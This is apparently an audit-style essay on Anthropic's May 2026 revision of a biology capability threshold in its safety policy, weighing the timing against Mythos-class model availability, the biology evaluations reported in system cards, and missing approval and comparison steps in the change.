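The changelog dates the new wording to version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June. The company therefore changed the threshold between 6 and 35 days before that release, after about three months with the models. Staff had time to learn how well the models did on biology tests, though this does not show that the models prompted the change. It also raises the question of whether any of the models would have met the February wording.

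Anthropic's policy names no tests for either version of the threshold, so the auditor has to look in the system cards. An auditor can start with METR's summary of the tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model. It lists trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of whether it could automate work on acquiring pathogens, and a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench. The auditor can then check later cards for the same tests and note when any of them disappears.

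None of the three directly measures whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. To measure this, evaluators might give safe design problems to teams of recent PhDs and compare teams that have the model with teams that have a specialist. Auditors should check the cards published since May for a test of this kind and for any finding that a model significantly helps well-resourced teams. Such a finding would come close to meeting the old threshold without meeting the new one.

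Anthropic did one of the five steps for revising a criterion well by publishing a redline of the exact changes. It gave only a one-line reason and no evidence. Its general rules specify who approves changes, but the changelog entry lists no approver, comment period, or comparison of models under both versions. Anthropic could still supply the comparison by stating whether its Mythos-class models would have met the February threshold and which test results support the answer.
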